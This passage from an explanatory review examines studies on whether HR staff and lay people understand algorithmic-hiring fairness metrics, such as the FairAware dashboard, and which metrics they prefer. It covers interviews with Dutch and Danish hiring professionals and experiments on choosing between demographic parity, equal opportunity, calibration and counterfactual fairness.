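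A correlation of 0.26 is also fairly normal for self-assessment. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, combined 115 samples with almost 37,000 people and found that self-rated and measured intelligence correlated at 0.30. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, got a similar result with an AI system. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlights that were supposed to mark the part of the chart it relied on. None of the participants' five self-ratings had an average correlation with accuracy above 0.24. When the highlights were only 55% correct, participants did little better than guessing, yet 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. These results give little sign that fairness metrics are unusually likely to produce false confidence.

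A weak correlation also doesn't mean that people generally overrate themselves. Verheyden and colleagues compare their result with Justin Kruger and David Dunning's research on people who are unaware of their own incompetence, and some participants fit that description. Two HR employees who did well on the screening questions about their profession gave superficial answers on the test, such as "because it is very clear." But several others rated themselves modestly and answered well. The researchers can't say whether overrating or underrating was more common, because nobody knows what test result corresponds to "agree" on a seven-point scale.

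In some studies of explanations, people underrated themselves after learning more. According to *Better Together?* (2024), earlier studies found that dense explanations of an AI system's inner workings raised tested understanding but lowered self-rated understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of user studies, reports that such explanations improved test results without significantly changing self-ratings. It also reports that self-ratings consistently fall when people have to apply what they think they know. Every FairAware participant had taken the test at least once before rating their understanding, which may have lowered their ratings. HR staff who read a dashboard at work without being tested may be more confident than these participants.

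### Naming the worst-treated group

Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) correctly named the group with the worst result for the attribute they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" where they should have written "female". Of the 14 who were wrong, four named the wrong group, eight were too vague, one named a metric and one didn't know. Roughly nine in ten of the participants who named a specific group were therefore right, and most of the failures were problems with understanding or answering the question.

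The display was not very demanding to read. The home page listed the three worst results, and for any other group participants had to find the lowest score. Some participants could also have guessed "women" or "older people" without opening the dashboard, because the planted biases matched common experience in hiring. A lucky guess was more likely for gender, which has three categories in the data, than for nationality, which has twelve. Planting an unexpected bias, such as one against men, would have shown how much people learned from the display.

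Test results, self-rated understanding and workload did not significantly predict who got the answer right. Time on task did (p = 0.011), and Verheyden and colleagues conclude that finding bias is achievable but takes time. They suggest several short assessments instead of one long session. This may be good advice, but their data can't separate the effect of time from the effect of diligence, because conscientious people take longer and are also more likely to name a specific group, such as "female", when the question asks for one. Randomly giving some participants ten minutes and others thirty would separate the two effects. Successful participants were also significantly younger (p = 0.020), yet Verheyden and colleagues call time the only significant predictor and report no result for time with age held constant.

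People do worse at spotting bias when no display ranks the groups for them. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the profiles of eight law graduates, each with a program's prediction of whether the graduate would pass the bar exam. The program predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Of the 28 people who saw only the profiles and predictions, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so when the researchers added accurate but irrelevant statistics. None of the 83 participants fully worked out the rule.

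Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether people notice bias before a program has produced any results. They showed people the photographs used to train an AI system that recognises emotions (Penn State, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*). In one version, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. Across three experiments with 769 people, most noticed no bias in the photographs and tended to suspect it only after seeing the system make more mistakes with Black faces. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, mainly when the sad faces were Black.

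These results are not directly comparable with FairAware's 60%. Verheyden and colleagues asked participants to name the group that experienced the most bias, while Correll and colleagues asked open questions about the program's performance and fairness and counted the answers that mentioned race or gender. At work, people may not be asked even these open questions unless checking is somebody's job.

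### The pages people liked and the pages they used

When asked which part of the dashboard had most helped them understand it, 28 participants named the information page, which explains each metric with an example. They averaged 45.0% on the test, about the same as everyone else (45.3%). The 22 who named the home page averaged 58.1%, against 39.3% for the rest. Most of the test marks concerned the overall score, which the home page displays. People who understood the score would naturally find that page helpful, so the large gap does not necessarily mean that the page helped them understand it.

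Fourteen people named the page with the weight sliders as most helpful, and 11 named it as least helpful. Of the 14 who liked it, 11 were job seekers. One participant said that seeing the score change with the weights made the idea easier to understand, while another felt too inexperienced to change anything.

People's opinions of a feature are a bad guide to its value, and the causal graph is the clearest example. It was designed for the task of finding what else might have influenced a bias, but only ten of the 70 participants used it for that. Seven people called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for the task, and two of the other five could not read it correctly in the test. Yet five participants who complained that the graph was hard to interpret got full marks on it.

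Software logs were no better as a measure of understanding. Neither the number of clicks nor the number of times participants hovered over a figure to read its explanation correlated with test results. Someone may hover over a figure because they are curious or because they are lost, and researchers can't tell which from the log.

### Were HR employees and job seekers really alike?

Verheyden and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups in understanding, workload or bias spotting, and they describe the groups as performing similarly. But with only 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Test scores had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If HR employees truly scored 11.5 points higher on average, or half a standard deviation, a study of this size would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

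The bias-spotting result is just as uncertain. The published test statistic corresponds to 23 successes in one group and 19 in the other, or 66% and 54%. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from 34 points in favor of the first group to 11 points in favor of the second. The finding that understanding did not predict success is also uncertain, because it rests on comparing the 42 people who succeeded with the 28 who did not.

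Showing that two groups are alike requires a different test. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Baer and colleagues did this when they compared fully correct highlights with 85% correct ones. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the 85% correct highlights. That difference was not statistically significant, but the data could not rule out a loss of more than 10 points, so they called the result inconclusive. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group to show that HR employees and job seekers differ by less than 10 points on the FairAware test.

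The groups did differ in how often they reported feeling overwhelmed. Verheyden and colleagues report 22 such participants in total, but their counts of 16 job seekers and 2 HR employees add up to only 18. Even if all four missing people were HR employees, a 16 to 6 split would still be unlikely to occur by chance.

Participants all took part online, in a single session with invented data and nothing at stake. HR employees reading figures about their own company would have more reason to concentrate, but they might also have reasons to ignore what they see.

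### From spotting a bias to overseeing a tool

Since most people can find the worst-treated group on a good dashboard, an employer might conclude that they are fit to oversee the tool. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. If the tool treats a group badly, the dashboard shows it.
2. A person who names the worst-scoring group has detected a bias.
3. A person who has detected a bias understands it well enough to decide what to do.
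4. A person who has decided what to do can do it, and will.

They roughly follow the conditions for effective human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Overseers need relevant information and must notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able and willing to act, and a workable intervention must exist.

Dashboards do not show every badly treated group. FairAware hides results for very small groups, which is reasonable because the figures would be unreliable and could expose individuals, but the worst-treated group may be among them. The overall score can also hide a problem by averaging. Group A, for example, scores 77.5 despite a converted impact ratio of 60. The score can also make the wrong group look badly treated. What-if fairness counts every recommendation that would change, including those of men who would lose a suggestion if the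 record listed them as women, so a group that benefits from bias can get a poor result on this metric.

Some group scores lowest in any ranking, so a person can name that group without having detected a bias. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer has to tell real problems from harmless variation. Measuring that skill requires knowing how often people report a bias when there is one and how often they report one when there is none. Verheyden and colleagues measured only something like the first rate. A participant who always named the lowest-scoring group would have passed their task, but would also have called a fair program biased. Including some displays without meaningful bias and letting participants answer "none" would fix this.

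FairAware's results weaken the premise about understanding more than any other. After using the dashboard, 30 of the 70 participants still scored zero for explaining the impact ratio. Someone like this who sees the ratio of 0.60 in the example of the 200 applicants can report that women fare worse, but she may not realise that the ratio leaves out qualifications, or that the tool selects qualified men and women at the same rate. She might also try to solve the problem by moving the sliders. Baer and colleagues observed a similar gap between predicting an AI's decisions and explaining them. Among people who saw fully correct highlights, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern behind them.

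It is still unclear how much understanding an overseer needs. Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who has read the dashboard once without grasping the metrics does not meet the AI Act's oversight requirement, and they recommend short comprehension checks during use. People who misunderstand the metrics will probably make worse choices when they have to weigh one metric against another. But the study did not score any such choices, so it can't show what test score would be high enough.

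Even an overseer who understands the bias may be unable or unwilling to act. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, the self-control to follow through on a decision, and suitable intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four requirements. Whether someone can spot a bias is evidence only about their knowledge. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), telling people that a model was biased did not by itself make their decisions fairer.

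Someone who can find the worst-treated group can still at least ask a better-qualified person to investigate. Gaube and colleagues divide the work this way in their example of a program that scores video interviews. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable, and can ignore it. A technician watches a dashboard of fairness metrics and can stop the program, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is really one of fairness. Each person has to know when to pass a concern on, and Gaube and colleagues found a risk, when they wrote out these roles, that two of the overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

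## What hiring professionals think of the metrics once they are explained

Hiring managers can understand a fairness metric and still reject it because they think it is unfair, expect it not to increase the number of women the company hires, or don't see how to apply it to a pile of CVs. Sarkar and Liem asked 17 hiring professionals in the Netherlands whether they understood five metrics and what they thought of them on each of these points. Most participants said they understood four of the metrics, but only two of the five seemed fair to most of them, and there was none that a clear majority expected to improve gender balance.

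### How the interviews worked

Sarkar and Liem contacted just over 80 people in 2022. Of these, 21 agreed to take part, and the researchers excluded four who had too little practical experience. The remaining 17 included HR managers, diversity officers, a chief executive and two specialists in psychological assessment, with between one and 40 years of experience. All had worked on diversity and inclusion in hiring, so they had probably thought about fairness more than the average recruiter has.

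The interviews were about the earliest stage of selection, when an employer removes clearly unsuitable applicants. The interviewer explained a metric in plain language, asked the participant to think aloud about it, and then showed a picture of applicants selected using it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how well they understood the metric, how fair it was and how much it would help gender diversity. They discussed whether it would work in practice but did not rate this.

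The interviewer never mentioned algorithms, because earlier research had found that people judge the same decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it, and Sarkar and Liem wanted opinions of the metrics alone. They told participants which applicants "a previous selection committee" would have chosen, as a substitute for the data that a program learns from. They did not say whether that committee had been biased.

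They also showed the metrics one at a time, because in an earlier study people who saw several options side by side had favoured the simplest.

| Metric | Self-rated understanding | Fairness, rated at the end | Would it help gender balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | High | Evenly spread | Divided, more doubts than support |
| Equal opportunity | High | Mostly unfair | Mostly no |
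| Calibration | Lower | Mostly unfair | Mostly unsure or no |
| Individual fairness | High | Mostly fair | Divided |
| Counterfactual fairness | High | Mostly fair | Mostly unsure or no |

Participants spoke freely, so the number who raised an objection is a minimum. Others may have agreed with it without saying so.

### Demographic parity

In the example participants discussed, 70 men and 30 women apply, and the employer advances 30% of each group, or 21 men and 9 women, to the next round. Sarkar and Liem report that everyone understood the rule, but eight participants said it would be fair only in an ideal world. Although it selected men and women at the same rate, a next round with 21 men and only 9 women did not look fair to them.

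Other participants disliked the rule because it takes gender into account at all. An HR trainee pointed out that the 70 men might all be poorly qualified, and the employer would still take 30% of them. Computer scientists similarly point out that an employer could choose carefully among the men and at random among the women and still have equal selection rates.

Eight participants doubted that demographic parity would improve gender balance, while five thought it could help. Both views can be right, because selecting men and women at equal rates preserves the gender mix of the applicant pool. A managing director whose company was 25% female expected the rule to help. If 30% of applicants were women and later hiring rounds treated men and women equally, the rule would raise the company's share of women, but only to about 30%. Participants who wanted more than that suggested a higher selection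 rate for women or at least one woman on every shortlist. One global diversity manager would first ask why so few women had applied, and whether the wording of the job advertisement was putting them off.

A board member asked what would happen with only three applicants. Thirty per cent of three is less than one person, so the rule is unusable in that case. Small companies would often have this problem.

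Three participants suggested making selection proportional to the applicant pool. Equal selection rates already do that, since women are 30% of the applicants in the example and 30% of those selected. The three may have meant something else, but their suggestion is hard to reconcile with the finding that everyone understood the metric.

### Equal opportunity and the earlier committee

Equal opportunity compares only qualified people, and in these interviews "qualified" meant that the earlier committee would have chosen the person. Most participants initially gave the metric 1 or 2 out of 5 for fairness, and nine of the 17 questioned or rejected the use of the committee's choices. They did not know who had sat on the committee or what it had looked for. Six said the committee's biases would carry over into the new selection. An inclusion specialist wanted to interview two of the people the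 committee had passed over, to find out what it had missed.

This objection is sound. Equal opportunity is calculated as if the recorded outcomes that a program learns to predict, which machine learning developers call the "ground truth", were correct. In the earlier example, managers had underrated 30 capable women, so a tool could look fair on their records and still favour men.

Four participants would have considered using the metric if they had known the committee's reasons. Knowing the reasons would help only if they revealed the bias. For example, a committee might say it preferred unbroken work experience, which sounds respectable but counts against women who have taken maternity leave.

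Sarkar and Liem's use of the committee also hides an inconsistency. They write that they avoided metrics based on false negatives, the good candidates whom an employer wrongly rejects, but equal opportunity depends on how many qualified applicants a tool rejects. They could calculate it in the example only because the committee had judged every applicant, and participants would not accept the committee's verdicts as the measure of who was qualified. Employers face the same dilemma, since past decisions cover everyone but may be biased, while evidence of job performance exists only for the people they hired.

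Some of the resistance to equal opportunity probably arose because the study did not mention algorithms, so the metric sounded like an instruction to consult previous decision-makers. One participant said that knowing somebody else's conclusion would interfere with making a selection, and another said that their organisation never asks a previous committee for its opinion. If recruiters were using an algorithmic tool, an auditor could check it against past decisions without the recruiters having to see them.

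### Calibration

Eleven participants found calibration confusing or illogical. Most rated its fairness at 3 or lower the first time, but 3 meant "don't know", so this group includes both people who thought it unfair and people who had no view.

Participants' comments were mostly about scoring candidates. One approved because they thought grading people on merit was fair, and others complained that they could not tell what the points were based on. Someone could dislike scores and still accept calibration, which requires only that a given score mean the same for men and women. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether hiring professionals would accept calibration if they understood it.

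A diversity officer worried that scores based on publications and grants would undervalue women. A calibration check could reveal this problem, because women with a score of 0.6 would turn out to be qualified more often than men with the same score. The officer also worried that the records of who was qualified might contain the same bias, in which case the check would not detect the problem.

### Treating similar people alike

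Individual fairness had the strongest support. Every participant rated their understanding of it at 4 or 5, and most also rated its fairness at 4 or 5. A recruiter with 23 years of experience called it "the most fair thing to do" but added that it made no sense. Eight participants said no two candidates are ever really alike.

An assistant professor who hires researchers gave the best example. A man and a woman finished their doctorates in the same year and have each published 16 papers since, but the woman has been on maternity leave twice, so she wrote hers in less working time. Whether the two candidates are alike depends on how the employer counts the leave.

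Two other participants objected that employers would not follow the principle. One expected a woman to be considered less fit for the job even if everything else was the same. Another said that after hiring 20 white men, a company would choose the white man again. These are good reasons to doubt that adopting the principle would change anything, but neither shows that the principle is unfair.

A chief diversity officer had a more fundamental objection, that treating similar people alike may be hard to defend while a historical injustice still needs correcting. Several others also thought giving minorities opportunities was more important, since the majority would lose little.

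### Counterfactual fairness and the second ratings

Ten participants agreed that changing only a candidate's gender should not change the decision. Seven of them doubted that the metric would improve gender balance or were unsure whether it would. These views are consistent, because a company that treats applicants the same regardless of gender will still hire few women if few apply. A board member said that groups starting far behind would need many rounds of hiring to catch up.

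The professor also noted that, in practice, an employer cannot simply switch the gender on a CV that mentions pregnancy leave. Other participants disagreed about whether gender should play any part in the process. Some wanted it hidden from employers, while others considered diversity a quality that a candidate brings to a team. The second group has a principled reason to reject counterfactual fairness, which forbids giving a candidate credit for their gender.

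At the end, participants rated the fairness of all five metrics again without access to their first ratings. Individual and counterfactual fairness lost some support, but most participants still considered them fair. Equal opportunity gained a little support, though its ratings stayed mostly negative. More participants took a position on calibration, usually against it. Opinions of demographic parity shifted the most and ended up the most evenly spread.

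After the professionals saw all five metrics together, their ratings of the most popular ones fell and their rating of an unpopular one rose. Such shifts often happen when people repeat an uncertain judgment, so seeing the metrics together may not have caused them. Sarkar and Liem treat the ratings as illustrations and draw no statistical conclusions from them. They warn against adopting whatever the participants liked best. The professionals were less negative about individual metrics than group metrics as ways to improve diversity, but research on credit scoring has found that enforcing individual fairness can widen the gap between groups.

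### What people at a Danish recruitment agency asked for

In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) instead asked people what they wanted from a fair system first, then looked for metrics that matched. They conducted 40 interviews with people connected to Jobindex, an agency that employs Kaya, runs Denmark's largest job portal and uses software to suggest CVs to its recruiters. They interviewed ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five client companies.

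When the interviewers asked people to define fairness, most said that everyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. Kaya and Bogers classify this as individual fairness. Later, when asked how to judge a list of 20 recommended candidates, many wanted to compare it with the pool of qualified candidates. In one example, five of the 25 qualified people in a database are women, so one in five of the people a recruiter contacts should be a woman.

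Kaya and Bogers describe this as a shift towards group fairness. The interviews may have encouraged it. Between the two questions, the interviewers gave their own definition of fairness, which was about different groups. Most participants also considered a search for an IT manager in which only men appeared near the top. And a list of names is difficult to judge without comparing groups.

Conditional demographic parity fitted these wishes best. It requires equal selection rates across groups for people who are alike on some legitimate factor, in this case being qualified for the job. If the recruiter in the example contacts ten of the 25 qualified people, eight should be men and two should be women, which is 40% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. The tool in the 200-applicant example also meets this requirement because it selects 80% of qualified men and 80% of qualified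 women, even though its impact ratio is only 0.60.

Conditional demographic parity addresses the HR trainee's complaint about unqualified men, but it looks almost the same as equal opportunity, which the Dutch professionals disliked. Both metrics compare selection rates among qualified people, and they differ in how someone comes to count as qualified. The Dutch participants had to accept an unknown committee's judgment of who was qualified, while people at the Danish agency mostly thought of the requirements in the job advertisement.

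The definition of "qualified" is therefore decisive, and Kaya and Bogers leave open who should set it. One sales manager they interviewed wanted to include personality, and another wanted to include cultural fit. If an all-male team judged cultural fit, few women might count as qualified, and the employer could satisfy the metric while selecting almost no women. Kaya and Bogers also warn that ordinary qualifications, such as work experience, can reflect past discrimination.

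Recruiters also pointed out that the metrics do not account for rank. They read a list from the top and lose interest, in one case at around the twentieth CV, so a woman in fortieth place gains little from being on the list. Kaya and Bogers therefore suggest adding a metric that does account for rank, such as one that compares a group's share of the top places with its share of the available pool.

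Only one of Kaya and Bogers's 40 participants fully supported equal quotas for men and women, whereas several of the Dutch professionals in Sarkar and Liem's study wanted higher selection rates for women. This may be because Sarkar and Liem looked for people committed to diversity, while most of Kaya and Bogers's participants were recruiters, salespeople and other agency staff. Neither group represents hiring professionals in general.

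The Danish participants also never judged conditional demographic parity. Kaya and Bogers inferred that it matched what the participants wanted. If someone had explained the metric to them, they might have raised as many objections as the Dutch interviewees did.

### Doubts that rarely stop a purchase

HR staff who buy a tool may never get the kind of neutral explanation that Sarkar and Liem's participants got. In *When technology aids in personnel selection*, an HTW Berlin interview given while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the machine learning researcher Helena Mihaljevic said that HR departments usually depend on what vendors tell them in sales meetings. She added that even the software's makers find fairness hard to evaluate.

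Knippschild, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Making Fairness Work*, interviewed 30 HR professionals, software developers and consultants, and found that their ideas of algorithmic fairness varied with their work and their organisation, so an HR manager and a vendor may mean different things when they call a tool fair.

Doubts about fairness do not necessarily make organisations reject a tool. King's Business School's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) reports on Elisabeth Kelan's interviews with 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers in Europe, the United States, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. The interviewees moved between two positions. In what Kelan calls "techno-optimism", they presented AI as a way to expose or reduce human bias. In "techno-hesitation", they acknowledged that the tools might discriminate,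 but then turned to audits, lawsuits, damage to the brand or human review. They treated discrimination as a legal and reputational risk, and managing that risk became part of the case for continuing to use AI.

Treating fairness as a legal risk can help, because an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to calculate impact ratios and act on a low one. But the work may end once the legal risk looks acceptable. In the example of the 200 applicants, selecting 42 women instead of 31 would raise the ratio above 0.8. A manager concerned only with liability could stop there, without asking whether the records understate how many women are qualified, the question Sarkar and Liem's participants kept raising.

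Kelan studied how people talk about AI hiring and did not test any tools, so the interviews can't show whether organisations that talk about risk treat applicants worse than those that talk about fairness.

### Misunderstanding or domain knowledge?

A hiring professional may reject a metric because the explanation failed to make it clear, or because they know something about hiring that the metric leaves out. The Dutch interviews contain evidence for both.

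Sarkar and Liem had participants rate their own understanding and asked no questions with right answers, so participants may have misunderstood the metrics without the ratings showing it. Saha and colleagues, by contrast, stated a metric as a hiring rule and tested what people thought it allowed. A self-rating is a poor substitute for such a test, because someone who has misread a metric may still feel sure they understood it. Listening to someone think aloud for more than an hour provides better evidence than a rating, and it clearly exposed the confusion about calibration. But it is less reliable at catching confident mistakes, such as asking for proportional selection when the metric already provides it.

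Domain knowledge better explains other objections. The trainee's point about unqualified men, the professor's about two researchers and the board member's about three applicants all concern real weaknesses in the metrics. Specialists can reach similar conclusions about what is practical. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of research from several disciplines, describes a fictional HR company choosing a metric to monitor its candidate searches. The company needs to assess fairness promptly, so it discards metrics that depend on later outcomes, including the rate at which it selects qualified people. Both the company and the Dutch professionals would set equal opportunity aside, the company because of the delay and the professionals because they distrusted the committee.

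Participants' distrust of equal opportunity seems to come mostly from domain knowledge, and their reaction to calibration mostly from misunderstanding, perhaps because of how the researchers presented it. The researchers had not formally tested whether their pictures were easy to use. Some participants rejected demographic parity because it does too little for women, and others because it considers gender at all. Both groups may have understood the metric, in which case a better explanation would not change their minds.

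Sarkar and Liem also presented the metrics as rules for selecting people, which is more demanding than using them to check a selection afterwards. An HR adviser said that equal selection rates should be "something to monitor but not to aim for", and the recruiter with 23 years of experience liked counterfactual fairness because it only checks for bias. New York's law similarly requires employers to publish impact ratios, but not to select the same share of each group. People who refuse to hire by a metric might still welcome an audit that reports it.

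Researchers could separate these explanations by first testing whether participants understand the metric, then varying the fact their objection depends on. For example, they could tell half the participants that "qualified" means chosen by an earlier committee, and the other half that it means passing a work test taken by every applicant and marked without names. If people who understood equal opportunity accepted it only with the work test, they were objecting to the use of the committee's choices, and better data would help more than a better explanation. If they rejected it in both cases, they probably object to any comparison of men and women by percentages. None of these interview studies tested this.

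## Choosing between metrics that conflict

Sarkar and Liem never asked the Dutch hiring professionals to choose between metrics, so the professionals could approve of two that no tool can satisfy at once, whereas an employer setting up a tool has to give one up. Researchers have used several methods to find out which metric non-technical stakeholders would choose, with widely differing results. Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in one experiment but was nobody's first choice in two later studies.

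### Picking the more discriminatory tool

People who can't define a fairness metric may still apply one when they judge tools. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to infer that metric from a series of simple choices. They showed participants ten invented people of different races and sexes, along with what each person went on to do and what two tools had predicted. Participants picked the tool they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

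A hiring version with five men and five women might look like this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men selected | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Unqualified men selected | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qualified women selected | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Unqualified women selected | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Selected in all | 3 men, 3 women | 5 men, 3 women |

Each tool makes two mistakes. Someone who wants equal selection rates will say tool B is more discriminatory, while someone who wants qualified men and women to have the same chance will say tool A is, because it misses a qualified man but no qualified woman.

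One answer is weak evidence, so a program combined up to 20. It began by giving four metrics a 25% probability each: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false-negative rates, and equal shares of errors among the people a tool flags. After each answer, it raised the probability of the metrics whose followers would be likely to give that answer. Suppose a follower of demographic parity would name tool B 70% of the time, a follower of equal accuracy 50% of the time, and followers of the other two metrics 30% of the time. If a participant names tool B, the probability of demographic parity rises from 25% to 39%. The program then chose the next pair of tools to distinguish between the metrics in as few questions as possible. In simulations, choosing pairs at random took at least 600 questions.

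Srivastava and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 people on predicting crime and another 100 on predicting skin cancer. With high confidence, the program matched 80% of the crime group and 73% of the skin cancer group to demographic parity. It didn't match most of the others to any metric. The result didn't vary much by education. In the crime scenario, demographic parity fitted 77% of people without a degree and 79% of the rest.

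The two tools in each pair were always equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy for equality. Srivastava and colleagues matched accuracy to keep it from influencing the answers, but employers can rarely choose between equally accurate tools. In the example of the 200 applicants, forcing equal selection rates lowers accuracy even in the best case.

Demographic parity is also the only one of the four metrics that people can judge without checking whether the predictions came true. One participant gave a typical explanation for their choice: "It expected only black females to reoffend." To test whether laziness explained the result, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people in each scenario a version that calculated every disparity for them. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario,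 so avoiding effort may explain part of the cancer result.

In a separate survey, participants had to give up some overall accuracy to get more equal accuracy for women and men. They chose between a tool that was correct for 89% of women and 99% of men, one that was correct for 90% and 92%, and one that was correct for 86% of each. More people favoured the first tool, the most accurate overall, when it predicted skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be. But the equal tool was the least accurate for women as well as men, so people may have rejected it because it helped neither group, not because they valued accuracy over equality.

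### Comparing models with stated error rates

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) showed 502 crowdworkers both sides of the trade-off. They told participants that a city was considering a model to decide who gets bail, and showed each of them two flawed models. In one pair, the first model mistakenly denied bail to 35% of both Black and white defendants, but was right about 79% of one group and 53% of the other. The second was right about 61% of each group, but mistakenly denied bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other. Other pairs involved the share of defendants who got bail and whether the model used race.

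Harrison and colleagues call a mistaken denial a false positive. In hiring, the equivalent is the tool rejecting a qualified applicant, so equalising mistaken denials corresponds to equal opportunity.

Between 54% and 57% of participants, depending on which race did worse, preferred equal rates of mistaken denial to equal accuracy, while 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy. Some participants may have chosen the model with equal rates of mistaken denial because it was more accurate overall. At the stated rates, if the two groups are the same size, that model is right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the model with equal accuracy.

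When white defendants were disadvantaged, participants preferred equal rates of mistaken denial to demographic parity by 47% to 16%. They had no significant preference when Black defendants were disadvantaged. Most comparisons had no clear winner, and in each of those at least 24% of participants leaned towards each model, so a city would have displeased a sizeable minority whichever it chose.

Answers also depended on whether the question asked about bias or fairness. Participants rated each model on both, and 39% rated at least one model as having little or no bias but also little or no fairness. One participant explained that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of both races was unbiased but still a lot of mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues asked which tool was "more discriminatory", which is closer to asking about bias, so a participant could pick one tool as more discriminatory and still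 think it was the better one to use.

In eight of the twelve versions of the comparison, a significant majority of participants (58% to 81%) preferred a human judge to both models, usually because a judge can consider each case individually. A survey that offers only the two models would count all these people as supporters of one model or the other.

### Rating outcomes and principles

Some researchers ask people to rate options separately, which lets participants like several or none. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) described a loan officer with $50,000 and two applicants who each wanted all of it. The 200 participants saw how likely each applicant was to repay and rated three ways of dividing the money: all to the applicant more likely to repay, half to each, or shares in proportion to their repayment rates. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the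 proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

People consistently rated the proportional split fairer than equal shares. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, except when the two rates were very different (90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%).

Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", and Srivastava and colleagues describe it as similar to calibration. But calibration concerns whether a score means the same thing in different groups, and this question didn't involve groups. The rule is also awkward to apply to hiring, because an employer can't divide a job. The nearest equivalent is a lottery in which the better applicant has a 64% chance of getting the job, and people who like the proportional split might well dislike the lottery.

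In a second experiment with 1,800 people, Saxena and colleagues added the applicants' race. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants rated giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than splitting it equally, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action. Harrison and colleagues found a similar pattern in bail decisions. Of the participants who rated a model that ignored race and granted bail to more Black than white defendants, 81% considered it mostly or completely fair. Fewer said so of the reverse model. A metric that only requires equal rates across groups ignores which group has been doing worse, which many people consider important.

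Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, asked 51 respondents about hiring itself, using 12 statements of principle that the researchers had matched to six fairness definitions. Respondents widely supported leaving sensitive attributes out of the decision. They also widely supported equal error rates across groups, among both qualified and unqualified people. They disagreed about demographic parity when the groups had different base rates.

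The method suits an employer who wants a list of requirements for a developer, since each principle corresponds to something the developer can measure. Its weakness is that respondents can agree with conflicting principles without choosing between them. Someone may want a tool both to ignore an applicant's sex and to reject qualified men and women at equal rates. A tool that never sees an applicant's sex may still reject qualified women more often, for example because it marks down career breaks. One way to equalise the error rates is to give women a lower pass mark, but then the tool has to know who is a woman. Burda and van Otterloo use a sample dataset to show that popular metrics can conflict in this way. A survey would need a further question to find out which principle respondents would give up.

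### Exploring a tool before choosing

In an interview, people can ask what a metric means before they judge it. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* reports interviews with people as they used an interface that the researchers had built for examining a child welfare tool's data and predictions. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), who extended the approach in *EARN Fairness*, report that some of these participants preferred equalized odds and others preferred demographic parity.

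Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people with no background in AI and gave each an hour with a dashboard about a credit-rating tool. The dashboard explained eight metrics in words and charts, and participants could click through to the individual applicants behind each figure. They then ranked their three favourite metrics.

Seven people put conditional demographic parity first. Here, that metric meant equal approval rates for people with, for example, the same type of job or similar savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, counting two people who ranked these equally. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one vote each. Nobody put demographic parity first, and only two people put it third.

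Two participants noticed problems with the favourite metrics. One pointed out that credit history and employment depend partly on age, so comparing people who are alike in those respects may hide unfairness to the young. Another saw that changing an applicant's recorded sex or age barely affected the tool's decisions, even though results differed greatly between age groups. The tool already met counterfactual fairness almost completely, so a lender could adopt that metric and change hardly anything.

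A later study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), let 30 people decide much more. Over nearly two hours, participants chose which of 20 facts about loan applicants the tool should not discriminate on, picked or invented a metric for each, and set how much unfairness they would accept. The researchers analysed 26 participants' answers.

On average, participants wanted to protect applicants from discrimination based on six facts. They most often chose sex, foreign-worker status and age, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different facts. Counterfactual fairness was the most common choice (31 of 128), followed by metrics that participants made up themselves (28), usually by combining existing ones. Again, nobody chose demographic parity.

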